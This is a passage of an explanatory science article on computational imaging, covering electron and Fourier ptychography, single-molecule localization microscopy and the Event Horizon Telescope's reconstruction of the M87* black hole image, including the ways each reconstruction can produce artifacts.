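Chen and colleagues then reconstructed a 21-nanometer-thick crystal of praseodymium scandate as a stack of 42 slices, each 0.5 nanometers thick. They used 300 keV electrons at a dose of 1.2 million electrons per square ångström. They also had to model the beam as a mixture of several waves, because electrons from a real source aren't perfectly in step. The image separated pairs of praseodymium atoms 0.59 ångströms apart and showed the much lighter oxygen atoms between the metal atoms.

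The remaining blur came mostly from the atoms themselves, which vibrate at room temperature. For praseodymium, the total blur was 0.28 Å, and vibration alone accounted for 0.23 Å. Independent blurs add as squares, so the microscope and algorithm contributed √(0.28² − 0.23²), or 0.16 Å. A better lens would make little difference to the sharpness of these atoms. The vibration figure came from X-ray measurements, and a separate electron measurement agreed with it.

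Reconstruction was slow, taking up to 100 iterations of about 45 minutes each on one graphics processor (GPU), or about three days. The dose of a million electrons per square ångström also rules out most biological samples, which would fall apart long before receiving that much. In simulations, though, the method needed less than a tenth of the dose that conventional imaging requires to identify oxygen atoms.

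Sample thickness remained a problem. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging thick objects with deep-sub-angstrom resolution and deep-sub-picometer precision*, raised the limit for silicon to 85 nanometers, about three times the usual maximum, and recorded detail as fine as 0.18 Å. They let the beam's distortions vary from one position to the next and used a hardware energy filter, which removes electrons that have lost energy in the sample.

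### Doing without the expensive lenses

Both the 2018 and the 2021 experiments used microscopes with aberration correctors. Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving sub-0.5-angstrom–resolution ptychography in an uncorrected electron microscope*, showed that the corrector wasn't necessary. They reached a resolution of 0.44 Å on twisted two-dimensional materials with a widely available commercial microscope, whereas earlier ptychography without a corrector had reached only 1 to 5 Å. Lens distortions can even help if the beam stays the same throughout the scan, because an uneven beam changes the diffraction pattern more as it moves, which gives the algorithm more information.

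*Reimagining electron microscopy* (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, 2024) gives the price of a suitable detector as a few hundred thousand dollars and that of a corrected microscope as up to $7 million. The university is describing its own research, and it compares an added part with a complete machine. The comparison is reasonable for a laboratory that would otherwise replace an uncorrected microscope it already owns. A laboratory with no microscope would save less, because it would have to buy one as well as the detector.

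An even simpler microscope may be enough for thin samples. *Sub-ångström resolution ptychography in a scanning electron microscope at 20 keV* (Blackburn, Cordoba and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the compact, low-energy type that many laboratories use to look at surfaces. The University of Victoria's *New technique boosts electron microscope’s clarity* gives the resolution as 0.67 Å.

### Fourier ptychography with an array of LEDs

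The optical version, Fourier ptychography, needs even less equipment. It keeps the lens of an ordinary light microscope and replaces the lamp with a flat array of LEDs. The computer switches on one LED at a time, and the camera takes a picture under each. Different fine detail reaches the lens each time.

The mathematics is nearly the same as before, with the picture and its Fourier transform exchanged:

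Iⱼ(r) = |F⁻¹[L(k) · Ô(k − kⱼ)](r)|²

Ô is the Fourier transform of the object, which describes it as a sum of stripe patterns. L is the lens opening, which passes only some of those patterns, and kⱼ is the shift produced by LED j. The lens opening has the same role as the beam, and changing the LED moves the stripe patterns across the opening. As before, the algorithm replaces the predicted strengths with the measured ones and keeps the phases. Neighboring exposures must again overlap, this time in the stripe patterns they record. The algorithm can also recover the lens's distortions and correct for them.

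In 2013 the first such microscope used a 2× lens with a numerical aperture of 0.08. When green light of 550 nanometers falls straight onto the sample, the lens can resolve stripes spaced no closer than 6.9 micrometers. If the LEDs light the sample at angles up to a numerical aperture of 0.42, the two apertures add up to 0.5 and the finest spacing falls to 1.1 micrometers. The image still covers the field of a 2× lens, which is about ten times as wide as that of a 20× lens. A pathologist can therefore record a large piece of tissue in fine detail without moving the slide.

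Fourier ptychography can make a cheap lens perform like an expensive one, but it can't resolve details smaller than the 196-nanometer limit of the best lenses. Neither the LED array nor a better algorithm for using it would help our biologist see a 50-nanometer detail.

### How reconstructions go wrong

Some errors, such as errors in the beam positions, make the predicted patterns disagree with the recorded ones, so the experimenter may notice them. If the sample drifts during the scan, the algorithm puts each exposure in slightly the wrong place, and the atoms look blurred or stretched. Jiang and colleagues saw such distortions over larger areas, though the image was still sharper than the conventional ones. Many algorithms now adjust the positions along with the object and the beam.

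A changing beam has a similar effect. In simulations of a crystal 20 nanometers thick, Yang and colleagues let the lens distortions vary during the scan. An algorithm that assumed a constant beam gave the atoms irregular shapes, and the measured distances between them had a scatter of 2.65 picometers. Allowing the beam to vary reduced the scatter to 0.08 picometers. At a thickness of 60 nanometers, the constant-beam algorithm failed to produce an image.

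Experimenters often don't know the thickness of the sample, and a wrong value lowers the quality of the image. Chen and colleagues repeated the reconstruction with different thicknesses and found that the mismatch with the data was smallest at 21 nanometers. The total phase shift through the crystal also stopped rising at about that thickness, because any further slices contained only vacuum.

Grid artifacts are harder to detect. If the beam moves in a perfectly regular grid, multiplying the object and dividing the beam by any pattern that repeats exactly once per step leaves the product P · O unchanged at every position, because the two patterns still line up and cancel after each step. The predicted diffraction patterns are therefore unchanged too. The false pattern lies in the null space, and it can appear in the image as a faint lattice with the spacing of the scan. The usual solution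 is to make the positions irregular, for example by moving the beam along a spiral, so that no pattern repeats with every step. An accurate independent measurement of the beam also works, because the algorithm can then keep the beam fixed.

Leakage between slices is also nearly undetectable. Features can move from one slice to the next if the wave hardly changes between them. When 300 keV electrons cross a 0.5-nanometer slice, stripes 0.5 Å apart shift in phase by about a fifth of a cycle, which is easy to measure. Stripes 1 nanometer apart shift by only about a two-thousandth of a cycle. The data therefore determine the sum of such broad features over neighboring slices but barely determine how that sum is divided, so a bright patch in one slice can be offset by a dark patch in the next.

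Chen and colleagues found that artifacts could appear when they used too many slices, especially with thick samples or inaccurate beam positions. They added a regularizer that makes the broad features of all the slices similar. (Researchers have begun using language models to write such regularizers.) It also blurs real differences between layers. In the experiment, they could distinguish features about 3.9 nanometers apart in depth, compared with 2.0 in a simulation at a similar dose. They attribute part of the difference to the stronger regularizer that real data required. Claims about which layer an atom occupies therefore deserve more caution than claims about its position as seen from above.

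### A neural network that takes five seconds

Because the defocus, sample thickness and other parameters are often uncertain, experimenters may have to run a slow algorithm several times before they get a good image. In *PtyRANNOSAUR*, Loehr, Raja and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to convert diffraction patterns into a two-dimensional phase image in one pass. On one NVIDIA A100 GPU, the reconstruction took about 5 seconds, compared with 30 minutes for PtyRAD, a standard iterative program, on the same data. Correcting the scan positions added about 20 seconds.

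All the training data came from simulation. The researchers took 16,000 crystal structures from a public database, added missing and substituted atoms, and calculated the patterns an electron beam would produce, including repeated scattering. Each of the resulting 6.4 million training examples had a block of 5 by 5 neighboring patterns as the input and a patch of the sample 3 Å wide as the correct answer. The patches are small to keep the network from simply learning that crystals repeat. The software joins many overlapping patches to make a full image.

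Loehr and colleagues tested it on 2,950 simulated materials left out of training. They measured the error as 1 minus the structural similarity index, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 for a perfect match. The median error was 0.053 for single patches and 0.020 for complete images, because averaging overlapping patches removes some of the mistakes. Judging by eye, they counted any error below 0.05 as a success. The worst 1% of materials had errors of about 0.33 or more, and their images were badly blurred. Reconstructions were poor for crystals tilted away from their main axes and for those with columns of atoms very close together.

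These figures apply to samples and settings like those in the training data. The model for samples about 10 nanometers thick worked well over a defocus range of about 8 nanometers, similar to PtyRAD's tolerance. In a test on a simulated platinum compound, setting the defocus 5 nanometers too low made the phase too weak throughout. Setting it 8 nanometers too high smeared the atoms and added peaks where the crystal had no atoms. In an unfamiliar material, these hallucinated peaks could be mistaken for real atoms.

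The network also ran on real data from sapphire, a layered aluminum film, gold particles and twisted molybdenum disulfide. Its images generally agreed with those of PtyRAD. In the twisted sheets, it clearly separated two columns 0.4 Å apart that PtyRAD barely separated. This might be a real improvement, or the network may have learned to make atoms narrower than they appear at room temperature, because its training simulations left out thermal vibration. Agreement between the two programs is also weaker evidence than agreement with a known structure, since poor data can cause errors in both.

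When a silicon sample drifted about 1.5 nanometers a minute, joining the patches on a fixed grid gave a blurred and slanted image. The correction step sharpened the image and brought the angle between the planes of atoms closer to the true 90°, but some slant remained. Loehr and colleagues warn that the correction can also treat real variation in the sample as drift and introduce a false slant.

A laboratory with different microscope settings may need to train its own model, which takes about 700 hours of processor time for the simulations and 64 hours on an A100. After that, the network produces an image in 5 seconds, so an operator can correct the focus or find a cleaner area while the sample is still in the microscope. However, the network doesn't check its image against the recorded patterns. Loehr and colleagues suggest using the image as the first guess for an iterative algorithm, which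 would make that comparison at every step and might need far fewer steps with this starting point.

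## Single-molecule localization: building a sharp image from separate flashes

Single-molecule localization microscopy could show 50-nanometer details with an ordinary lens. Neighboring molecules glow in different frames, so software can find the center of each blurred spot separately and plot about a million centers as a map.

*Deep Learning for Localization Microscopy in 2D and 3D* (Goldenberg, Xiao and Shechtman, 2026) traces the idea to the late 1980s, when researchers began to follow single particles by finding the centers of their spots. This worked only if the particles were far apart. In 2006 four groups independently found ways to do it in a crowded sample. Eric Betzig and colleagues introduced PALM, in which light switches on a few fluorescent proteins at random, and each one glows until it burns out. Samuel Hess and colleagues reported a similar method, FPALM. STORM, from Michael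 Rust, Mark Bates and Xiaowei Zhuang, used dyes that can switch on and off repeatedly. The fourth, PAINT, used labels that glow where they briefly stick to the sample. These methods reach a resolution of tens of nanometers, roughly ten times finer than that of a conventional fluorescence image.

### From flashes to a map

A typical recording has 1,000 to 100,000 frames, with 10 to 100 molecules glowing in each. *Complementarity of PALM and SOFI*, a study of the structures that anchor cells to a surface, describes a typical analysis. The software finds peaks at least four times as bright as the background and fits a bell-shaped curve to each one. The center of the curve is the molecule's estimated position.

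The microscope also drifts during the recording. A drift of 50 nanometers in ten minutes would be invisible in an ordinary picture, but it would ruin a map accurate to a few nanometers. The researchers add gold particles, which are visible in every frame, and subtract the particles' average movement from all the positions. Finally, the software plots the positions, either by counting them in a grid of tiny pixels or by drawing each one as a small spot whose width shows its uncertainty.

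In the forward model, each frame is a sum of point spread functions plus background light and noise. The unknowns are a few numbers for each spot, mainly its two coordinates and its brightness, rather than the brightness of every pixel. This makes the inverse problem much easier than sharpening a crowded image, provided that each spot comes from one molecule.

### How precisely software can locate a flash

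Each photon from a molecule lands at a random place within the blurred spot. If the spot has a standard deviation s, the average position of N photons has an error of about s/√N, so 1,000 photons and a spot of 100 nanometers give about 3.2 nanometers. Pixels and background light make the error larger. Thompson, Larson and Webb (2002), in *Precise nanometer localization analysis for individual fluorescent probes*, derived a formula that includes both. Rieger and Stallinga, in *The Lateral and Axial Localization Uncertainty in Super-Resolution Light Microscopy*, write it in nearly this form:

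Δx² = (s² + a²/12)/N · (1 + 4τ)

τ = 2πB(s² + a²/12)/(Na²)

Δx is the error in one direction, a is the width of a pixel, and B is the average number of background photons per pixel. The term a²/12 appears because the camera records which pixel a photon hit but not where within it. τ is the background relative to the brightness at the center of the spot.

Suppose the pixels are also 100 nanometers wide and the background noise is 3 photons per pixel. Photon noise is the square root of the average count, so the average background count, B, is 9. Then s² + a²/12 is 10,833, τ is 0.061, and Δx is about 3.7 nanometers. Thompson's original formula leaves the a²/12 correction out of the background term and gives 3.6 nanometers.

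Both figures are too optimistic. Kim Mortensen and colleagues later showed that the 1 in the brackets should be 16/9 for least squares, the usual fitting method, which raises the error to 4.7 nanometers. Least squares treats every pixel as equally noisy, although the bright pixels at the center of the spot have more photon noise than the dim ones at its edge. Maximum likelihood fitting accounts for this difference. For that method, Rieger and Stallinga replace the bracket with 1 + 4τ + √(2τ/(1 + 4τ)), which gives an error of 4.1 nanometers.

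They checked this formula on a recording of protein filaments in preserved human cells. Many molecules glowed for several frames, so the scatter among successive estimates of the same molecule's position directly measured the error. The measured error was about 3% larger than predicted. The background was fairly strong, with τ averaging 0.53, and at that level the two fitting methods differed by only about 3%.

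The number of photons matters even more when the background is strong. Thompson and colleagues found that the error then falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N. With 100 photons and the same background of 9 photons per pixel, maximum likelihood fitting gives an error of about 21 nanometers. That photon count is near the bottom of the range for a fluorescent protein in a living cell.

### Why precision is not resolution

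With an error of 4.1 nanometers, the map can separate only molecules that are farther apart than that. Repeated estimates of one position form a cloud, and its width at half its maximum density is about 2.35 times the error, or 9.6 nanometers here. For the molecule that gave 100 photons, the cloud is 49 nanometers wide, barely narrow enough to show the biologist's 50-nanometer detail. In a 2025 study of sugars on the surface of human cells, *Ångström-resolution imaging of cell-surface glycans*, STORM located molecules to within about 10 nanometers but had a resolution of 25 nanometers.

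The map must also contain enough points. A dotted line with wide gaps doesn't show its bends, however accurate the dots are. In *Deep learning massively accelerates super-resolution localization microscopy* (2018), Ouyang, Aristov and colleagues simulated a network of filaments that a complete map would show at a resolution of 23 nanometers. Such a map needs 60,000 localizations under a strict rule that requires five times the minimum density of points. With only 6,834, the resolution was about 85 nanometers, even though the individual positions were just as precise.

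The software locates the dye, which sits some distance from the protein because the label has its own size. Reinhardt and colleagues measured the distances between paired copies of the protein Nup96 in the pores of the cell nucleus. Electron microscopy shows the two copies about 10 nanometers apart sideways and 3 in depth, but their fluorescent labels were 11.9 and 5.4 nanometers apart. Collecting more photons would make the label distances more precise but would not bring them closer to the distances between the proteins.

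Some molecules never appear. *Accounting for Limited Detection Efficiency and Localization Precision in Cluster Analysis* (Shivanandan, Unnikrishnan and Radenovic, 2015) reports that PALM detects less than 60% of molecules, because many of the fluorescent proteins fail to switch on. Suppose a receptor always occurs in pairs and the microscope detects each member with a probability of 60%. Both members would appear in 36% of the pairs, only one in 48%, and neither in 16%. More than half of the visible pairs would therefore look like single receptors.

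### One molecule counted as a cluster

The opposite error is to count a molecule more than once. Many biologists use these maps to check whether proteins in the cell membrane cluster, which can affect how a cell responds to signals. Suppose 100 proteins lie far apart, each label flashes four times, and each measured position has an error of 10 nanometers. The map will then contain 400 points in 100 tight groups. Anyone who counts each point as a separate molecule would conclude that the protein forms clusters of four.

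Software usually merges flashes that are close together in space and time. Rieger and Stallinga combine positions in consecutive frames if they are closer than three times the sum of their uncertainties. *Single-molecule localization microscopy reveals molecular transactions during RAD51 filament assembly*, a study of a DNA-repair protein, treated detections in up to 10 consecutive frames as one molecule. Such rules work for a dye molecule that stays on for several frames, but one that goes dark for longer and then returns is still counted twice. Allowing longer gaps catches more repeats but also merges separate molecules that are close together and happen to flash one after the other.

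No cutoff avoids both mistakes, so a claim about clusters needs a separate measurement of how often one label flashes, for example on a slide where the labels are too far apart to be confused with each other. Shivanandan and colleagues derived corrections to common cluster statistics for missed molecules and position errors, but they require good estimates of how many molecules were missed and how large the errors are.

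### Labeling in turn to separate closer molecules

Repeated flashes become useful if the experimenter knows which molecule they came from. In *Ångström-resolution fluorescence microscopy*, Reinhardt, Masullo and colleagues (2023) used this knowledge to separate molecules less than a nanometer apart, with a method called resolution enhancement by sequential imaging (RESI).

It builds on DNA-PAINT, in which each target carries a short strand of DNA. Matching strands with a dye attached float in the surrounding liquid and briefly bind to the target, producing a flash each time. The dye is constantly renewed, so a target can flash hundreds of times. Averaging the positions of K flashes from one target reduces the error to σ/√K, where σ is the error of a single flash.

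Averaging doesn't help if two targets are 2 nanometers apart and carry the same DNA, because their clouds of positions overlap and nobody can tell which flash came from which target. RESI gives neighboring targets different DNA sequences. The experimenter adds the dye strand for the first sequence, records thousands of frames, washes the strand out, and repeats with the next. Each round contains only well-separated clouds, so the software can average the positions in each cloud and then combine the rounds.

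The most demanding test used DNA folded into flat rectangles, with pairs of binding sites about 0.7 nanometers apart. In one rectangle, the researchers measured a distance of 0.85 ± 0.17 nanometers. The average structure from 42 rectangles gave 0.95 ± 0.26 nanometers. Each site flashed about 254 times, which reduced the position error to 0.13 nanometers. A standard commercial microscope with an oil-immersion lens imaged an area 67 micrometers wide in 100 minutes.

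Aligning the rounds is critical at this scale. Averaging removes random vibration, but it doesn't remove a fixed shift, such as one that moves every molecule in the second round by one nanometer. Each DNA rectangle carried its own alignment markers, which let the software correct its shift and rotation separately. Cells have no such built-in markers, so the researchers used gold particles and reached a precision of about 1 nanometer. The sub-nanometer distances have therefore been measured only in artificial DNA structures so far, not between proteins in cells.

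In cells, the labels also attached at random, each carrying one of four sequences. Two neighboring proteins therefore receive the same sequence a quarter of the time, and RESI can't separate those pairs. Using more sequences reduces the problem but requires more rounds. The software also rejected groups of flashes that came mostly in one short burst, since these suggest that a dye strand stuck to the sample instead of binding repeatedly to a target.

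The researchers then studied CD20, a membrane protein that the cancer drug rituximab targets. According to a model fitted to the RESI data, 47% of the molecules in untreated cells were in pairs and 53% were on their own, although CD20 looked evenly scattered in ordinary DNA-PAINT images. After treatment with rituximab, the pairs formed chains. Earlier electron microscopy of protein extracted with detergent had not settled whether they formed chains or closed rings. The researchers used hamster cells engineered to make a tagged version of CD20, so the proportions may differ in a patient's blood cells.

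Others have since extended the method. *Low-affinity exchangeable probes for super-resolution and long-term fluorescence imaging*, an October 2026 review, reports a resolution of 0.9 nanometers for individual sugars on the surface of preserved cells. In 2025, *Super-resolution imaging in whole cells and tissues via DNA-PAINT* described RESI on a spinning-disk confocal microscope, which rejects out-of-focus light and so can image deeper into a sample. The measured positions of single flashes had errors of 3.3 to 4.0 nanometers. The method is still slow; the CD20 recording took 4.4 hours. *Accelerated Left-Handed DNA-PAINT Using Fluorogenic Probes* (2026) addresses this with dyes that brighten when they bind, which improves the chemistry without changing the software.

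### What happens when flashes overlap

Recording is faster when more molecules glow in each frame, but then their spots overlap. Suppose two parallel filaments are 150 nanometers apart and one molecule on each flashes in the same frame. Software designed to find one molecule per spot puts a point midway between them, where the sample is empty. If this happens often enough, the map shows a false third filament.

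The risk rises quickly with density. If 0.2 molecules per square micrometer glow at random positions in a frame, about 4% of them have a glowing neighbor within 250 nanometers. At 2 per square micrometer, the share is 32%. It would be higher on filaments, which crowd the molecules into narrow lines.

*Super-resolution fight club*, by Sage, Pham and colleagues, compared how well 36 software packages performed at these two densities. The organizers simulated the recordings, because nobody knows the true position of every molecule in a real cell, but they used spot shapes measured on real microscopes. An earlier competition, in 2013, covered only flat images, while in this one the packages also had to find each molecule's depth. In the most popular technique for measuring depth, a cylindrical lens stretches the spot in one direction above the focus and in the other direction below it, so the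 depth can be worked out from the spot's shape.

The table gives the best package's results for that technique. The last column shows the number of correctly detected molecules divided by the total number of correct, missed and false detections.

| Simulated recording | Sideways error | Depth error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few spots, strong signal | 27 nm | 29 nm | 85% |
| Few spots, weak signal | 39 nm | 60 nm | 86% |
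| Many spots, strong signal | 51 nm | 66 nm | 66% |
| Many spots, weak signal | 76 nm | 101 nm | 58% |

Weak light made the positions less precise but hardly affected how many molecules the best software found, whereas crowding affected both. The losses from crowding may be acceptable in some experiments, since ten times as many spots per frame can make the recording ten times as fast.

The choice of software mattered even under the easiest conditions. The average package had a sideways error of 38 nanometers, a depth error of 66 nanometers and a detection score of 74%. Most packages did well near the focus, where the best came within 25% of the theoretical limit. They differed mainly on molecules farther from the focus, whose spots are larger and dimmer. A laboratory using an average package could therefore get a noticeably better map from its existing recordings by switching to a better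 one.

### Networks that separate overlapping spots

Neural networks are good at this kind of fitting, partly because their training data are easy to make. A program can place simulated molecules at random, blur them with the microscope's point spread function, add noise, and record the correct answers. Deep-STORM, which Goldenberg and colleagues describe as the first such network, processed about 20,000 molecules per second and handled densities of up to about 6 per square micrometer.

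DECODE, now one of the most widely used methods, returns a list of molecules with an estimated uncertainty for each position. It also uses neighboring frames, since a molecule often glows in more than one. It beat all the earlier methods on all 12 of the public competition's datasets. Its developers also recorded structures in a living cell in 3 seconds.

*In-depth single molecule localization microscopy using adaptive optics and single objective light-sheet microscopy* (2025) describes how a laboratory uses DECODE. The researchers measured the point spread function from spots at 45 places across the field of view, trained the network on recordings simulated from that measurement, and then ran it on the real frames. According to Cyber Valley's *Machine learning improves biological image analysis*, the simulations include information about both the microscope and the physics of imaging.

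The assumptions DECODE adds are about the flashes. Its simulated training data specify the shape of a spot, how bright it is, how long it lasts and how many others are likely to be nearby. The data contain no filaments or pores, so the network has not learned to turn scattered molecules into a familiar structure. However, if the simulated spots have the wrong shape, the positions can be wrong throughout the map.

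Spot shapes also vary across a large image, because a lens performs worse away from its center. Goldenberg and colleagues report that a network trained with this variation reduced sideways errors by 36% and depth errors by 30% in simulations. *One-click image reconstruction in single-molecule localization microscopy via deep learning* (Saguy, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDS, another way to reduce such mismatches. AutoDS estimates the imaging conditions in each part of a recording and chooses the best match from a library of trained networks. The user doesn't have to retrain a network, but the library must contain a suitable one.

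### Networks that fill in missing flashes

ANNA-PALM saves time by recording far fewer frames and predicting the complete map from them, rather than by locating more molecules per frame. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on pairs of maps from the same recordings, one made from all the frames and the other from a small fraction of them. For microtubules, the filaments that help give a cell its shape, seven complete 10-minute recordings were enough. The trained network then produced a detailed image from a new 9-second recording.

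With the same approach, the researchers imaged more than 1,000 cells in about three hours, whereas most studies at the time covered fewer than ten. The network was trained only on images of untreated cells, but it also worked on cells treated with drugs that straighten or break up microtubules, so it had evidently learned something more general than the layout of one normal cell.

But the network supplies the missing detail from a prior about biological structure. The few recorded flashes show roughly where a filament runs, and the network fills the gaps with what filaments usually look like. In simulations where the network received only an ordinary blurred image, it joined, split, merged or displaced filaments in crowded areas. Adding 6,834 localizations corrected most of these errors, but some remained where filaments were densest. In real cells, stray flashes sometimes led the network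 to draw features that the complete map didn't contain.

Nuclear pores are ring-shaped, and the network produced clear rings from one-tenth of the frames. The map from all the frames showed mostly broken rings, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to poor labeling. They are probably right, which would make the network's image closer to the real pores. But if a mutation had removed part of a ring, a network trained to produce complete rings might fill in the missing part. For mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, the network reproduced the overall shape well but was less accurate about where the labeled protein lay along the membrane.

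ANNA-PALM can compare its result with an ordinary blurred image of the same cell and produce a map of likely errors. In tests, this map highlighted crowded areas and a filament segment that the researchers had deliberately moved. The map would miss errors too fine to change the blurred image. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the method fails for molecules scattered entirely at random, because there is no pattern for the network to learn. ANNA-PALM is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a membrane protein such as CD20 forms pairs, but useful for surveying the microtubules of a thousand cells and choosing which to record in full.

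## The Event Horizon Telescope: an image from a few scattered dishes

Astronomers who image a black hole have no fuller recording to check the result against, whereas the developers of ANNA-PALM could compare a quick map with a full recording of the same cell. The best-known image from the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) shows the surroundings of M87*, the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87, about 55 million light-years away. In April 2017, seven telescopes at five sites (in Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico, Chile and Spain) observed M87* on four nights. They captured only a small part of the information in a complete image, and the software had to supply the rest.

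### How a pair of telescopes measures one stripe pattern

The EHT observes radio waves with a wavelength of 1.3 millimeters, and its two most distant sites were 10,700 kilometers apart as seen from M87*. Dividing the wavelength by that distance gives a resolution of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians, or about 25 microarcseconds (µas). A degree contains 3.6 billion microarcseconds. The ring in the finished image is about 42 µas across, less than twice the resolution.

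Nobody can build a dish that wide, but two ordinary dishes that far apart can pick up equally fine detail. Radio receivers, unlike light detectors, record the phase of a wave as well as its strength. Each site stores the incoming wave along with the time from an atomic clock. A computer later multiplies the recordings from two sites together and averages the product. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, writes the forward model for an ideal pair as a Fourier transform:

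V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

I(x, y) is the brightness of the sky in the direction (x, y). The numbers u and v are the east–west and north–south distances between the two dishes as seen from the source, measured in wavelengths. V, which astronomers call a visibility, gives the strength and position of a single stripe pattern on the sky. Dishes that are farther apart measure finer stripes. A pair 5,000 kilometers apart measures stripes with a spacing of 54 µas, and the most distant pair measures stripes with a spacing of 25 µas.

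As the Earth turns, (u, v) for each pair traces part of an ellipse, which adds stripe patterns. On each of the four nights, the telescopes made between 7 and 25 short observations of M87*. Pairs of telescopes at different sites measured stripe spacings from 25 to about 160 µas, with wide gaps between the elliptical tracks. Ignoring noise, any change to the sky that affects only the unmeasured patterns lies in the null space.

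The readings suggested a ring before anyone computed an image. For a thin ring of diameter d, measured in radians, the strength follows the Bessel function J₀(πdu), where u is now the total distance between the dishes in wavelengths. This function first reaches zero when πdu is 2.405, which for a ring 46 µas across happens at 3.4 billion wavelengths, or about 4,400 kilometers. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019) reports a deep dip at that distance and another near the longest distance between dishes. But a disk or a pair of blobs can cause similar dips, so the strengths alone don't determine the shape.

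### Combinations that cancel errors at a telescope

The air above each telescope delays the wave by an amount that changes within seconds, so the phase from one pair of telescopes is nearly useless by itself. Each delay affects only one telescope, so adding the phases from the three pairs in a triangle of telescopes cancels the delays.

Suppose the true phases for the pairs AB, BC and CA are 20°, 30° and −10°, which add up to 40°. The air adds 50° at telescope A, −20° at telescope B and nothing at telescope C. Each pair's phase shifts by the difference between the errors at its two telescopes, so the readings become 90°, 10° and −60°. They still add up to 40°. This sum, the closure phase, depends only on the source and on random noise. It is zero on every triangle of telescopes for a single point of light, and either 0° or 180° for any source that looks the same after half a turn. Some of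 the closure phases of M87* were clearly different from both, so the source had to be lopsided.

Errors in strength cancel in a similar way, with four telescopes instead of three:

closure amplitude = |V_AB| · |V_CD| / (|V_AC| · |V_BD|)

In a closure amplitude, each telescope appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so an error that scales its readings cancels out. This helped in 2017, when the telescope in Mexico had trouble staying on target. Its readings on the first night needed a typical correction of about 50%, but the closure amplitudes that included it needed none.

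N sites form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which give (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 independent closure phases and N(N − 3)/2 independent closure amplitudes. Five sites give 10 pairs, 6 closure phases and 5 closure amplitudes. Each pair measures a strength and a phase, so the 10 pairs produce 20 numbers at any moment. The 11 closure quantities are combinations of these numbers that are free of telescope errors. The remaining nine combinations also depend on nine unknown errors, five in strength and four in relative phase.

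### What CLEAN and regularized maximum likelihood leave to the analyst

Two of the collaboration's programs computed an image 128 µas wide with 64 by 64 pixels. At a resolution of 25 µas, a field of that width holds only about 26 independent values, so most of the 4,096 pixels add no real detail. The software must put all the light somewhere inside the field, so a field that is too narrow can create false structure.

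CLEAN, a method from the 1970s, begins by setting every unmeasured stripe pattern to zero and adding up the rest. This produces a picture of the sky blurred by the array's point spread function. With so few telescopes, this function has a central peak surrounded by strong false peaks, or sidelobes. CLEAN finds the brightest spot in the picture, treats it as a point of light, subtracts part of the pattern such a point would make (including its sidelobes), and repeats. Finally, it redraws each point as a smooth blob, which for M87* was 20 µas wide.

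Between rounds, self-calibration adjusts the strength and phase of each telescope's signal to agree better with the current image. It can change the nine uncertain numbers but not the closure quantities. The analyst decides where CLEAN may place points, how much weight each telescope gets, and when to stop.

Regularized maximum likelihood, or RML, minimizes the usual combination of misfit and regularizer, but with several of each:

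J(I) = Σ α_D χ²_D(I) − Σ β_R S_R(I)

Each χ² measures the misfit to one kind of data, such as the closure phases, and is close to 1 when the image fits the data to within the noise. Each S is a regularizer that rewards either smoothness, dark space, flat areas with sharp borders, or similarity to a round blob. The analyst chooses the regularizers, their weights, the starting image and the width of the field. RML can fit the closure quantities directly, so it depends less on self-calibration.

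### Four blind teams and 49,000 combinations of settings

With so many choices, a group that expects a ring could easily adjust the settings until one appears. The collaboration therefore split its imaging experts into four teams and forbade the teams to discuss their results, or even the quality of the data, with each other. Two teams used RML and two mainly used CLEAN. After seven weeks, all four submitted an uneven ring about 40 µas across and brighter in the south. The rings differed in thickness, brightness and how the light varied around them. The teams had also assumed different totals for the light from the source, ranging from 0.42 to 0.94 jansky (the standard unit of radio brightness).

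Blind teams can still share an expectation, and everyone involved knew that black hole theory predicted a bright ring around a dark center. The second stage depended less on judgment because the researchers wrote automatic scripts for three programs and ran them with every combination of a range of settings, including some they expected to fail.

The researchers tested the scripts on simulated data from four objects that produce dips in strength like those of M87*: a ring, a crescent, a disk, and two blobs 32 µas apart. The simulations used the real telescope positions and noise levels and added random errors at each telescope. They kept a combination of settings if its image of M87* fitted the closure data reasonably well and its images of the test objects were, on average, at least as sharp as the array's nominal resolution.

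| Program | Method | Combinations tried | Combinations kept | Ring diameter on April 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 | 40.7 ± 2.6 µas |
| eht-imaging | RML | 37,500 | 1,572 | 41.0 ± 1.4 µas |
| SMILI | RML | 10,800 | 529 | 42.3 ± 1.6 µas |

DIFMAP met the first condition only after the researchers allowed an extra 10% error in its data. To check that the test objects hadn't determined the result, they also chose settings with one object left out. When that object was the disk, all three programs still reconstructed a disk from the disk's data.

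The collaboration's overall estimate of the ring's diameter is 42 ± 3 µas. The image also helped test two conflicting estimates of the black hole's mass. The motions of stars in M87 imply about 6.2 billion solar masses, which would produce a shadow about 38 µas across, while the motions of gas imply about 3.5 billion, which would produce one of about 21 µas. The collaboration compared the ring with simulated black holes and arrived at 6.5 ± 0.7 billion solar masses, which agrees with the estimate from the stars.

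Other features are less certain. In a test with a simulated crescent, the RML programs placed the brightest side at 141° when the true direction was 150°. The images also show bright knots along the lower half of the ring, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they were real. The eht-imaging program still produced a ring when they left out the data from Hawaii. It also produced one without Mexico, but with the bright side reversed. The ring came out badly when they left out either Chile or Spain. An image computed only from closure quantities recovered both the diameter and the brighter south, so poor calibration could not have produced either.

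### The dispute over the M87* ring

In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) used CLEAN on the public EHT data and got a different image, with a bright core, a knot about 33 µas away, another feature to the west, and a jet several thousand µas long. Telescopes at longer wavelengths had shown the jet for decades, and its absence from the EHT image was one reason they doubted that image.

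Miyoshi and his co-authors base their main argument on the point spread function, whose first sidelobe lies about as far from the central peak as the ring is wide. The array measured no stripes with a spacing near 40 µas, and they argue that this gap in the data, together with a narrow field, created the ring. They also obtained a ring from simulated data for a single point of light.

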